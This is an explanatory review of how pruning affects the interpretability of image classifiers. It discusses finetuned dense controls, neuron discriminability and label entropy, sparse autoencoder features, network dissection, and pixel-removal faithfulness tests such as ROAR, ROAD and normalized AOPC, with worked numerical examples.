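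Extra training is easier to overlook. In *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) pruned image classifiers in rounds and measured how much of each attribution map fell on the labelled object. They report "sweet spots" where accuracy and the map scores improved together, at 15% sparsity for an 18-layer ResNet and 25.8% for a 50-layer one. However, each round adds a full training schedule, and they don't describe a dense network that received the same extra training. Longer training could also raise accuracy, so it may explain part of the improvement.

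Both models also need the same training data and the same test images. Their confidence matters because many scores use the model's probabilities, which finetuning can raise without any pruning. If a measure counts units, the total number of units matters too. Suppose 200 of a layer's 1,000 units match a concept, and pruning removes 500 of the others. The count is still 200, but the share rises from 20% to 40%. Training the same design from another random seed gives a somewhat different network, so one sparse model and one dense model may differ by chance.

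### The finetuned dense control

Zhang's study of pruned vision transformers, whose framework is called IMPACT, shows how much the choice of dense model can matter. The version of November 2026 covers DeiT-III and DeiT-B, two ImageNet classifiers with similar designs but different training. Zhang mainly examines networks with 70% or 90% of their weights removed, using two pruning methods. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. The other method, Wanda, also considers how strong a signal each weight usually receives:

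score of a weight = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖

Here W_ij is the weight from input j to unit i, and ‖X_j‖ is the overall size of input j across a set of sample images. For each unit, Wanda removes the incoming weights with the lowest scores. Suppose a unit has a weight of 0.5 on an input of size 1 and a weight of 0.3 on an input of size 4. Magnitude pruning would remove the 0.3 weight first, but Wanda would remove the 0.5 weight first, because its score is 0.5 and the other weight's is 1.2.

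After pruning, each network trained for two more passes through the ImageNet training images. Some networks learned from the correct labels, while others learned by distillation, imitating the probabilities that the original dense network gives for each image.

The finetuned dense control is the original network trained for the same two passes on the labels, but without pruning. For distillation, the original network itself is the control, because a dense network trained to imitate itself has nothing to learn.

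Finetuning DeiT-III without pruning lowered its accuracy from 83.7% to 81.6%, raised its mean confidence from 0.78 to 0.89, and changed its top prediction on 10% of the images. After the same finetuning, networks pruned with Wanda to remove 10%, 30% and 50% of their weights reached 81.5%, 81.7% and 81.6% accuracy. The network with 10% of its weights removed is about two points less accurate than the original, and nearly all of that loss comes from finetuning.

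### Discriminability and label entropy

Zhang's main neuron measures capture how well a unit separates one class from the others and how many classes its activation is spread across. For each class, they apply to the units that most affect that class's logit.

Discriminability is computed from the AUROC, written A, which is the probability that the unit is more active on a random image of the class than on a random image of another class. For example, suppose a unit has activations of 5 and 3 on two photographs of zebras, and 4, 1 and 0 on three photographs of other classes. The zebra photograph has the higher activation in five of the six possible pairs, so A = 5/6 ≈ 0.83.

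A useful unit can also be less active on the class than on other images, and so count as evidence against it. Its A is then below 0.5. Discriminability treats both kinds of unit alike by taking the larger of two values:

discriminability = max(A, 1 − A)

A unit that is no help in recognising the class scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

Label entropy measures how widely a unit's activity is spread over the classes. A vision transformer divides an image into small patches, and the measure uses the unit's strongest response, positive or negative, to any patch. Let P(c) be the share of the unit's total response that comes from images of class c. The label entropy is then

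H = −(sum over all classes c of P(c) · log P(c))

With natural logarithms, a unit's entropy is 0 if it responds to only one class and 6.91 if it responds equally to all 1,000. A unit that responds equally to 25 classes and to no others has an entropy of 3.22.

### How the control changes the result

The table gives Zhang's results for DeiT-III, with the neuron measures taken in the last of its 12 blocks of layers.

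| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Discriminability | Label entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dense model | 83.7% | 0.78 | 0.853 | 3.23 |
| Finetuned dense control | 81.6% | 0.89 | 0.773 | 3.40 |
| 70% pruned with Wanda, finetuned on labels | 80.4% | 0.86 | 0.791 | 3.39 |

Finetuning alone lowered discriminability by 0.080, as shown by the control, which was finetuned but not pruned. Pruning recovered a little of that loss, leaving the pruned model 0.018 above the control but 0.062 below the original. A comparison with the original alone would therefore suggest that pruning made the units worse at separating classes. Label entropy was higher after pruning than in the original, but almost the same as in the control, so finetuning can explain that increase as well.

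A milder finetune, with a learning rate ten times lower, has a similar effect. The dense network kept an accuracy of 83.0%, but its discriminability still fell to 0.798. This is slightly above the pruned model's 0.791, so whether the dense or the pruned model scores higher depends on which finetuned network is the control. The standard control is fairer because it used the same learning rate as the pruned model.

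Distillation also reverses the result. The distilled 70% model has a discriminability of 0.818, higher than that of the model finetuned on labels. But its control is the original network, which has a discriminability of 0.853, so pruning followed by distillation lowered discriminability by 0.035.

The small gain from pruning did not carry over to DeiT-B either. Zhang reports these comparisons as effect sizes, which are the average difference across classes divided by how much that difference varies between classes. For label finetuning, the effect of pruning on discriminability was +0.65 in DeiT-III (95% interval 0.43 to 0.90) and −0.55 in DeiT-B (−0.74 to −0.36). Finetuning without pruning had larger effects, which were negative in both networks (−3.01 in DeiT-III and −1.60 in DeiT-B).

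If pruning concentrated information about a class in fewer units, one or two units should identify the class better than before. Zhang tested this by using half of the test images to pick the most informative units and fit a simple classifier to their activations, then evaluating the classifier on the other half. In the early blocks, the best single unit reached an AUROC of 0.766 after 70% pruning, compared with 0.782 in the control. Eight units together reached 0.880 after pruning and 0.884 in the control. The later blocks showed no change, so there is no sign that 70% pruning concentrated the information.

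Even with the control, the pruned model is 1.2 points less accurate, and at 90% sparsity the gap grows to 20 points, so differences at that level may have more to do with lost ability than with sparsity. But without the control, a reader would have blamed pruning for a change that finetuning caused. Zhang found that finetuning also affects scores based on removing pixels.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

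If a network stores its concepts in superposition, measures of single units may miss them. Researchers can instead apply the same measures to the features of a sparse autoencoder.

An autoencoder trained on the dense model may not suit the pruned one. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) finds that pruning a language model changes the activations its autoencoder was trained on, and that the middle layers are the most sensitive. This supports Zhang's choice to train a new autoencoder for each vision model. Each autoencoder had 24,576 possible features, of which about 128 could be active per image.

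Compared with finetuned controls, pruning lowered the discriminability of the autoencoder features in both networks, with an effect size of 0.57 in DeiT-III and 0.41 in DeiT-B. The DeiT-III features also spread over more classes after pruning, while the DeiT-B features showed no clear change. So pruning slightly improved DeiT-III's single units but made its autoencoder features worse.

The feature results are less certain than those for single units, because the autoencoders did not fit all the models equally well. They explained 99.3% of the variation in the original network's activations, 96.1% in the control's and 94.1% in the pruned model's. Between 68% and 86% of their features were dead (never active). A lower score may reflect a poorer autoencoder rather than a more tangled network. Retraining the autoencoder for the original network gave the same average discriminability, 0.687, so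 chance differences in its training probably do not explain the drop.

Averages can be stable even when individual features are not. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained several autoencoders on the same language model, changing only the random seed, and found that fewer than 4% of the features in one had a close counterpart in another. But 50% to 80% of the features matched between autoencoders for a dense model and a lightly pruned one.

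They conclude that the second figure reflects real effects of pruning because it is so far above the first. Part of that gap probably arises because the two autoencoders behind the second figure started from the same random values. This could also affect their most striking result, that rarely active features survive pruning best. After magnitude pruning had removed 30% of one model's weights, 76% of the rarest features still had a match, compared with 15% of the most frequent. Training seldom adjusts a feature that is seldom active, so rare features may match partly because they stayed near their shared starting values.

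Borobia and colleagues also pruned without retraining, and some of the models became much worse at predicting text, so these comparisons mix the effect of sparsity with that of damage. Whether a feature survived did not indicate its importance, since ablating the 100 best-matched features changed the model's output about as much as ablating the 100 worst-matched ones.

### Matching units to concepts

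Discriminability and label entropy refer only to the classes the network was trained to recognise. A unit that detects wheels would respond to cars, buses and tractors, and so have a fairly high label entropy, although a person could immediately name what it detects. Network dissection can find such units.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, combined several sets of images with labels for more than a thousand concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept. To score a unit in a convolutional network:

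1. Run all the images through the network and record where in each image the unit is active, and how strongly.
2. Find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed.
3. Enlarge the unit's grid of activations to the size of the image and mark the region above the threshold.
4. Compare this region with the region that shows the concept, over all the images.

The score is called intersection over union, or IoU:

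IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one region)

If a unit marks 60 pixels, the concept covers 80, and they share 20, then the IoU is 20/120, or about 0.17. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for a concept if its IoU exceeded 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since two regions of 100 pixels each need to share only eight.

They also asked people whether the labels described the image regions that activated the units. Raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human-written labels for units in a classifier's last convolutional layer that people could interpret. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, partly because the image collection had few suitable concepts for such simple units.

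Another experiment shows that equal accuracy does not guarantee equal interpretability. Bau and colleagues used a random rotation to replace a layer's 256 units with 256 mixtures of them. The next layer could exactly undo the rotation, so the network's outputs would stay the same for every image, but the mixtures matched 80% fewer concepts than the original units.

Ordinary design choices also affected the number of detectors. Tripling the number of units in a layer produced many more detectors at a similar accuracy. Adding batch normalisation, a common step that rescales activations during training, sharply reduced their number, although accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. Networks trained from different random seeds had similar numbers of detectors. A comparison of sparse and dense models therefore needs to keep the design and layer widths the same, or something other than sparsity may explain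 the result.

### What earlier studies of pruned networks found

In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (2019), Frankle and Bau used network dissection to study pruning. They trained a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, removed 20% of its weights, reset the remaining weights to their values from early in training, and trained it again. They repeated this cycle many times and ran the experiment from three random initialisations. Each pruned network trained again from near the start, so its final weights had received about as much training as those of the dense network, which avoids much of the problem with ordinary finetuning.

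Frankle and Bau examined 2,048 units near the end of the network and counted those with an IoU above 0.05 as interpretable. Pruning removed individual weights, not units, so the total number of units stayed the same. The number of interpretable units stayed about the same until 16.8% of the weights remained, then gradually fell. Accuracy began to fall at about the same point. They concluded that the weights the network did not need for accuracy were not needed for interpretable units either, and that removing them did not create more such units.

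The number of interpretable units can stay stable while individual units change. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the units that had been interpretable in the dense network were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still matched the same concept. So only a little over half of the originally interpretable units kept their concept.

*Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) is less favourable, reporting that heavy pruning merges different visual patterns even when accuracy is maintained. The two findings may be compatible, because network dissection gives each unit only its best-matching label. A unit that begins to respond to a second concept could still pass the lenient threshold.

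von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, used a different measure, the Mechanistic Interpretability Score. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, developed this score to replace a test with people. The idea is to show someone images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, and then ask which of two new images will activate it more. A program makes the choice instead, by judging which images look alike, and its scores correlate well with results from people.

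Von Rad and Seuffert pruned GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, by removing single weights, whole filters or input channels. The correlation between the share of weights removed and the average score was 0.092, which they considered insignificant. They also found high scores in pruned networks that had not been retrained and were only 0.1% accurate, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. They suggest this could happen if a network's units mainly distinguished colours, which would make the units easy to predict but would not help the network recognise objects.

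To control for the extra training, they trained an unpruned GoogLeNet for 50 more passes through the training data. It reached 72.1% accuracy, just below the best pruned network's 72.3%. But they report only this control's accuracy, not its interpretability score, so their study does not separate the effect of pruning on the units from that of retraining. The two effects could have cancelled out, as they partly did for discriminability in DeiT-III.

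The lack of an effect could also mean that measures of single units do not vary much between models. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), a large study with human participants, found no practically relevant differences in interpretability between the units of vision models that differed in size, training data and other design choices. If such large changes have little effect on how well people can interpret units, pruning may also have little effect.

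### A claimed collapse under extreme sparsity

Roy, Misra and Singh (2026) make a much stronger claim in *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, concluding that extreme sparsity inevitably destroys interpretable features. Their experiment tested sparse activations, not sparse weights. They attached a sparse autoencoder to a small network that learns to reproduce computer-generated pictures of simple shapes. During training, they reduced the number of autoencoder units that could be active at once from 500 to 50. By the end, 34% of the 8,192 units were dead on one set of pictures and 63% on a more complex set.

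These results do not support such a general conclusion. The study does not describe a network trained for the same time with 500 active units, so we cannot separate the effect of the limit from the effect of further training. Its tables are also inconsistent. For the simpler pictures, one gives 1,188 specialised units at the limit of 50, but another gives 1,188 at the limit of 500 and 328 at 50. The number of specialised units either fell by 72% or did not fall, depending on which table is right.

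Dead units are also a poor measure of interpretability. A unit that is never active doesn't help explain the network, but it doesn't make the other units harder to understand either. In Zhang's experiments, the share of dead autoencoder features was highest for the original dense network, at 86%, and lowest for the 70% pruned one. When Roy and colleagues trained for another 100 passes at the limit of 50, the number of specialised units fell by 54% for the simpler pictures but rose by 82% for the more complex ones, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent collapse.

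### Reporting a comparison

Since both models can classify the same images, it is best to compare them class by class. Some classes are easier than others in any network, and subtracting the control's score from the sparse model's score for each class removes much of this variation. The effect size that Zhang uses is

d_z = (average of the differences) / (standard deviation of the differences)

The effect size d_z measures how consistent a difference is across classes, not how large it is, so a report should also give the average difference. For example, differences of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 in five classes average 0.02 and have a d_z of 2.8. Differences of −0.06, −0.04, 0.02, 0.08 and 0.10 also average 0.02, but have a d_z of 0.28. If the differences follow a bell curve, the effect size of 0.65 in DeiT-III means that pruning raised discriminability in about three out of four classes.

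Significance tests are less informative here because, with 1,000 classes, even a small difference would count as significant. An effect size of 0.1, for example, gives a p-value of about 0.002. Zhang instead bases conclusions about units, features and attribution maps on the size and direction of the effect, and gives an interval for each. For the units, Zhang calculates the intervals by repeatedly drawing a random set of classes and recalculating the effect.

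Such intervals show how much the result depends on the choice of classes, but not how much it would vary if the networks were trained again. Suppose discriminability varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.01. The difference between one pruned network and one control would then have a standard deviation of 0.014, and the observed gain of 0.018 could easily be chance. Averaging five runs of each would reduce the standard deviation to 0.006, making a gain of 0.018 much more convincing. An autoencoder adds another source of random variation, so it needs several seeds of its own.

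Researchers should also choose the measure, the layers, the number of units and the control before they see the results. An earlier version of Zhang's study scored units by plain AUROC. On that measure, units in the last block of DeiT-III average 0.351 in the original network, 0.458 in the control and 0.406 in the 70% pruned model. Pruning therefore seems to improve the units compared with the original and worsen them compared with the control. Discriminability gives the opposite result. It is the better measure because it treats evidence for and against a class alike, and a unit that reliably signals the absence of a class is also informative. But a researcher who chose the measure and the control after seeing the results could use these three networks to argue either that pruning helps or that it harms.

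## Removing pixels to test what the image marks

If a gradient image marks the pixels that a classifier depends on, erasing those pixels should change the classifier's output more than erasing others. Pixel-removal tests check this on the trained model, which randomization tests cannot do, and they provide the main numerical evidence that pruning makes gradient images more faithful. They work better for comparing two saliency maps of one model than for comparing two models, because one model's confidence may fall faster than another's whichever pixels are removed.

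### Deletion, insertion and infidelity

Most of these tests follow the same steps:

1. Rank the pixels of an image by their values in the attribution map.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with something uninformative, such as black.
3. Record the model's confidence in its original answer, or its accuracy over many images.
4. Continue down the ranking until no pixels are left, and summarise the resulting curve by an area.

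Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed two scores of this kind. The deletion score is the area under the confidence curve. If p_0 is the probability of the predicted class for the intact image, and p_k is its probability after k of N equal steps, then

deletion = (1/N) × (sum over k from 1 to N of (p_(k−1) + p_k) / 2)

A low score is good because it means confidence fell soon after the first pixels disappeared. The insertion score uses the same formula but starts from a blank image and adds pixels in ranked order, so a high score is good.

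Other studies call the deletion order "most relevant first", or MoRF, and also run the reverse order, "least relevant first" or LeRF, in which a good map keeps confidence high for as long as possible. They often report the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average loss of confidence:

AOPC = (1/N) × (sum over k from 1 to N of (p_0 − p_k))

Here is a five-step example with invented numbers:

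| Share of pixels removed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, map's order | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Confidence, random order | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The averages of neighbouring values for the map's order are 0.75, 0.475, 0.275, 0.15 and 0.075. They add up to 1.725, and dividing by 5 gives a deletion score of 0.345. The random order scores 0.515, which is 0.17 worse. The AOPC of the map is (0.30 + 0.55 + 0.70 + 0.80 + 0.85) / 5 = 0.64.

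Suppose a second model has half this confidence at every step. Its curve has the same shape, but its deletion score is 0.17, which looks twice as good, and its AOPC is 0.32, which looks half as good. Raw scores therefore depend on the model's confidence as well as the quality of the map.

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, does not use a ranking. It treats the map as a prediction of how much the output will change:

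infidelity = average over I of (I·Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²

Here f is the model's output, Φ is the map, and I lists how much to subtract from each pixel. I·Φ multiplies each of these amounts by the map's value for that pixel and adds up the products. The average covers many choices of I, and a low value is good. (For maps such as Integrated Gradients, whose values already include the size of the pixel, I has to be rescaled first.)

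The four-input network from the first section outputs 6 for the input (1, 2, 0, 1), and its gradient image is (2, 2, 0, 0). Setting x2 to zero means subtracting (0, 2, 0, 0). The drop predicted from the image is 4, and the output falls from 6 to 2, so the error is zero. Raising x3 by 2 means subtracting (0, 0, −2, 0). The predicted change is zero, but the output rises to 7, so the squared error is 1. The infidelity, averaged over these two changes, is 0.5, and other changes would give another value. Doubling all of a model's outputs also doubles its gradients and so quadruples the infidelity, even though the ranking of the pixels stays the same.

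### What to put in place of a removed pixel

Every pixel in an image needs a value, so the researcher must choose what replaces the removed ones. The simplest choice is a constant, such as black or the average colour. This takes almost no computation, but it produces images unlike any that the model saw in training.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a 50-layer ResNet fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. But when they trained new networks on photographs damaged in the same way, accuracy reached 63.5%. The damaged photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and the original network failed largely because it hadn't been trained on images like these.

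Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which removes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network from scratch on the result and measures its accuracy. In a small artificial task, only four of 16 inputs carried information, and they deliberately ranked those four last. Without retraining, accuracy still fell early, which made this worst possible ranking look informative. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until the 12 useless inputs were gone.

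On photographs, removing pixels in the order given by the most familiar maps (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation) lowered the retrained networks' accuracy no more than removing random pixels. Using the order given by VarGrad or a squared version of SmoothGrad, which both combine many noisy gradient images, lowered accuracy far more than random removal did.

Retraining is expensive. To compare one dense and one sparse model with a single attribution method, five levels of removal and five training runs per level, a researcher would have to train 50 networks. It also changes the question, because the retrained network is not the one that produced the map. Suppose a zebra's stripes appear in two places, the dense model uses both, and the sparse model uses only one. A correct map of the sparse model marks one place, and a network retrained without it can simply learn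 to use the other. ROAR would then give the sparse model's map a worse score than the dense model's, although both are correct. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy can hide the importance of a pixel. They also advise masking any inputs that the original model is known to ignore before retraining, since the new network might otherwise start using them. This applies to sparse models whose wiring leaves some pixels disconnected. (DiffROAR, a later variant, retrains separately on the highest-ranked and the lowest-ranked pixels.)

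Another problem is that the shape and position of the erased area can reveal the class. If the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right, a good map marks the object, so the erased area is on the same side. A retrained network can infer the answer from the position of the hole, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) measured this leak on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A network given only the locations of the removed pixels reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

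Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills each gap with a weighted average of the surrounding pixels:

filled pixel = (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) / 6 + (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours) / 12

If the direct neighbours have brightness 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, and the diagonal ones 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, the filled pixel gets 0.35 from the direct neighbours and 0.15 from the diagonal ones, for a total of 0.5. Where several adjacent pixels are missing, the program solves their equations together. It then adds a little random noise, so that a network cannot recognise the filled pixels by their smoothness.

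The filled images look more natural, so retraining matters less. Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods with and without retraining, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.84 for MoRF and 0.94 for LeRF. When the removed pixels were filled with a constant colour instead, the correlations were 0.15 and 0.09. ROAD therefore skips the retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from more than an hour to 33 seconds.

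Interpolation can restore information the test was supposed to remove. A single missing pixel usually resembles its neighbours, so filling it in restores most of the information, while the middle of a large gap is lost. The test therefore favours maps that mark solid regions over maps that mark scattered dots.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found such a bias in both ROAR and ROAD. They first erased half of each photograph in a bird dataset without using any model or map. Retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when the missing pixels were chosen at random, but only 28% when they formed a single random rectangle. They then blurred attribution maps before using them to rank the pixels. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81.

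This may partly explain why speckled gradient images did so badly under ROAR. It also makes it harder to compare a dense model with a pruned one. If pruning makes the gradient image smoother, the ROAD score can improve even if the image is no more accurate.

### Steeper curves after light pruning

Two studies led by Suwal used ROAD to compare pruned and dense image classifiers, and both concluded that pruning makes attribution maps more faithful.

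In the traffic-sign study, Suwal and colleagues trained VGG-16 networks on American and German signs, and a ResNet-18 on the American signs. They pruned individual weights or whole filters, before or after training, and finetuned some of the networks for 50 more passes through the data. For each network, they removed pixels in the order given by plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad in turn.

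On the American signs, nearly all the pruned VGG-16 networks lost accuracy faster than the dense one, mostly while the first 40% of the pixels were being removed. The main exception, for plain gradients, was a network from which whole filters were removed before training. On the German signs, the curves of the dense and pruned networks overlapped, which does not fit the study's conclusion that pruning consistently helps.

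The two sets of signs also differed in how much pruning had lowered the networks' accuracy. On the American signs, the dense VGG-16 was 97.6% accurate and the pruned ones were between 91.3% and 95.4%. On the German signs, pruning individual weights lowered accuracy by less than two points, and in some cases not at all. So the VGG-16 curves were steeper where pruning had lowered accuracy more, as they would be if networks damaged by pruning were simply more sensitive to missing pixels. But one pruned ResNet-18 was more accurate than the dense network (99.4% against 98.3%), and its accuracy still fell faster as pixels were removed.

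The dense ResNet-18 had an almost flat curve, and Suwal and colleagues took this to mean its maps were unfaithful. It could also mean the network can recognise a sign from almost any part of it. Removing pixels in random order would help to separate these explanations, since following a faithful map's order should at least lower accuracy faster than random removal does.

The other study, *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. It removed the smallest weights over several rounds, until 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% or 70% were gone. After each round, it reset the remaining weights to their starting values and retrained them. Accuracy stayed between 83.1% and 85.6%, compared with 84.2% for the dense network, so a loss of accuracy is a less likely explanation here.

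The effect of pruning depended on the attribution method. With plain gradients, the ROAD curves were already steeper at 10% to 20% pruning, and the AOPC was highest at 20%. With Integrated Gradients, pruning up to 20% had little effect and sometimes made the first part of the curve slightly shallower. Improvements appeared only beyond 30% and were largest at 50% to 70%.

The appearance of the maps did not follow the same pattern. By eye, the Integrated Gradients maps looked clearest at 10% to 30% pruning and became noisier again at 50% to 70%, where their ROAD scores were best. If ROAD is right, the best-looking maps were not the most faithful. If the best-looking maps were the most faithful, ROAD was measuring something else at heavy pruning. (Unlike in the traffic-sign study, the Gini index rose with pruning, but it levelled off at 10% to 20% and so did not track the ROAD scores of Integrated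 Gradients either.)

Neither study reports what happens when pixels are removed in random order. The traffic-sign study also doesn't report results for a dense network given the 50 additional training passes, so extra training may explain some of the steeper curves. It cannot explain all of them, because networks pruned without finetuning also had steeper curves on the American signs, but those networks had no finetuning to repair the damage from pruning. In the ImageNette study, resetting the weights makes extra training less of a concern, but the study doesn't report repeated training runs, so some of the differences between pruning levels may be due to chance.

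### Pruned models can lose confidence whichever pixels disappear

When Zhang compared dense and pruned vision transformers, including the random order changed the conclusion. Zhang used 2,000 ImageNet photographs and an attribution method designed for transformers, and replaced pixels with zeros, 224 at a time, both in the order given by the map and in random order. Zhang also ran the insertion test, starting from an all-zero image.

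The table shows the average areas for DeiT-III. The pruned models are the ones Zhang pruned with Wanda and finetuned on labels. "Gain" is the difference in area between the map and the random order, with positive values favouring the map.

| Model | Confidence | Deletion: map | Deletion: random | Deletion gain | Insertion: map | Insertion: random | Insertion gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
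| Original dense model | 0.775 | 0.216 | 0.394 | 0.178 | 0.599 | 0.394 | 0.205 |
| Finetuned dense control | 0.889 | 0.210 | 0.385 | 0.175 | 0.708 | 0.384 | 0.324 |
| 30% pruned | 0.891 | 0.206 | 0.396 | 0.190 | 0.702 | 0.397 | 0.305 |
| 50% pruned | 0.886 | 0.205 | 0.389 | 0.184 | 0.706 | 0.388 | 0.318 |
| 70% pruned | 0.857 | 0.180 | 0.317 | 0.137 | 0.662 | 0.316 | 0.346 |
| 90% pruned | 0.591 | 0.084 | 0.093 | 0.009 | 0.354 | 0.093 | 0.261 |

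Pruning shrinks the maps' gain over random deletion from 0.18 in both dense models to 0.14 at 70% pruning and 0.01 at 90%. In the most heavily pruned model, erasing the pixels that the map ranks highest lowers confidence hardly any faster than erasing pixels at random. The deletion score alone would suggest that pruning improves the maps, because the area falls from 0.210 in the control to 0.180 at 70% pruning and 0.084 at 90%. But the area for random pixels falls even more, from 0.385 to 0.317 and 0.093.

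DeiT-B, the other network, shows the same decline, from 0.14 to 0.10 and −0.01. Zhang concludes that the better deletion scores reflect fragility rather than better explanations. This is convincing for the raw scores, because the score also improved for a random order, which contains no explanation.

Finetuning also affects these scores, mainly by changing the model's confidence. It raised the dense model's insertion area from 0.599 to 0.708. When each image's area is divided by the model's confidence in the intact image, the change is much smaller, from 0.770 to 0.790, and the 70% pruned model scores 0.766. Finetuning appears to have little effect on deletion before this division. After it, the deletion score falls from 0.265 to 0.223 with finetuning alone and to 0.197 at 70% pruning, so finetuning made more difference than pruning did. Dividing by confidence does not correct for fragility,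 because a fragile model can be just as confident in an intact image as a robust one.

These results do not refute the two ROAD studies. Zhang filled the gaps with zeros, and a pruned network that reacts badly to zeros may cope well with interpolated pixels. The networks and attribution methods also differed. The amount of pruning matters most, because the table shows no added fragility at 30% or 50%, where the random areas are slightly higher than in the control, and much of what Suwal and colleagues reported came from networks with 10% to 30% of their weights removed. The kind of fragility Zhang found is a more plausible explanation for the ImageNette results at 70%.

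Zhang's lightly pruned models do not much support the ROAD results either. The deletion gain is slightly higher than the control's at 30% (0.190 against 0.175), but the insertion gain is slightly lower (0.305 against 0.324).

### Every model has its own best and worst score

Subtracting the random score helps, but it does not make two models fully comparable, because a deletion area cannot be negative and so the gain cannot exceed the random area. For the 90% pruned model, even a perfect map could have gained at most 0.093, about half the gain of the dense models' maps.

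Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, examined this problem for language models. They begin with two simple models that add up four inputs, each equal to 1:

- Model A = 0.2·x1 + 0.3·x2 + 0.1·x3 + 0.4·x4
- Model B = 0·x1 + 0.1·x2 + 0.7·x3 + 0.2·x4

Both models output 1, and the correct attributions are the weights. Removing model A's inputs one at a time, from most to least important, lowers its output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, so its AOPC is 0.75. For model B, the total drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, so its AOPC is 0.90. Model B scores higher because it relies on fewer inputs, even though both maps are correct.

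This applies to pruning because Suwal and colleagues expect pruned networks to rely on fewer features. If they are right, the ROAD curves should become steeper after pruning even if the maps are equally faithful before and after. Relying on fewer pixels might still make a network easier to understand, but that is a property of the network, not of its maps, and Edin and colleagues recommend measuring it separately.

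Two further examples show how fragility raises the score. In the first model, one pair of inputs contributes 0.7 and another contributes 0.3, each as long as at least one of its inputs is present. In the second model, the pairs contribute the same amounts, but only if both inputs are present. The first model is robust to losing one input from a pair, while the second is fragile because it loses the pair's whole contribution. Over all possible removal orders, the AOPC is between 0.325 and 0.60 for the robust model and between 0.65 and 0.925 for the fragile one. The worst possible map of the fragile model therefore scores higher than the best possible map of the robust one.

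Normalized AOPC corrects for this by placing each score between the model's own limits:

normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible AOPC) / (highest possible AOPC − lowest possible AOPC)

The best order always scores 1 and the worst scores 0, so the perfect maps of models A and B both score 1. Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of the N inputs. For longer inputs, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds an order one input at a time and keeps only the B most promising candidates at each step. This takes about B × N² runs of the model.

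Edin and colleagues tested the correction on 12 language models that classify text. On the same short reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Normalization often changed which model's explanations ranked as more faithful, but it rarely changed the ranking of attribution methods within one model. On a set of news articles, the correlation between the rankings before and after normalization was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods. They also list 11 published studies that compared raw scores across models and may need rechecking.

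Nobody appears to have applied this correction to pruned image classifiers, and it would be impractical at full resolution. With 50,176 pixels and B = 5, a single photograph would take about 12.6 billion runs. Removing whole square patches, with 196 patches per photograph, would reduce this to about 192,000 runs, which is feasible for a small sample of images.

Zhang's averages allow a rough substitute. The deletion gain can be at most the random area, and the insertion gain can be at most about the model's confidence minus the random area. As a share of these limits, the gains are:

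| Model | Deletion gain as share of limit | Insertion gain as share of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Finetuned dense control | 45% | 64% |
| 70% pruned | 43% | 64% |
| 90% pruned | 10% | 52% |

By this estimate, the maps of the 70% pruned model are about as faithful as the control's, and those of the 90% pruned model are less faithful. The estimate is cruder than normalized AOPC, because it uses limits that no real map could reach and divides averages instead of correcting each image. Still, it suggests that much of the fall in the deletion gain at 70% pruning comes from the smaller range available to a fragile model.

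### Faithfulness scores disagree

In Zhang's table, pruning to 70% also moves the two gains in opposite directions, lowering the deletion gain from 0.175 to 0.137 but raising the insertion gain from 0.324 to 0.346. The 70% pruned model that learned by distillation likewise has a lower deletion gain than the original dense model (0.117 against 0.178) and a higher insertion gain (0.256 against 0.205). A researcher who reported only one of the two tests could claim that pruning made the maps better or worse, depending on which test they chose.

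The random order again helps to explain this. A fragile model becomes confident only when it has most of an image, so adding random pixels helps it very little, and the map can beat the random order by a wider margin. In the deletion test, removing random pixels already lowers a fragile model's confidence quickly, so the map has a smaller possible advantage.

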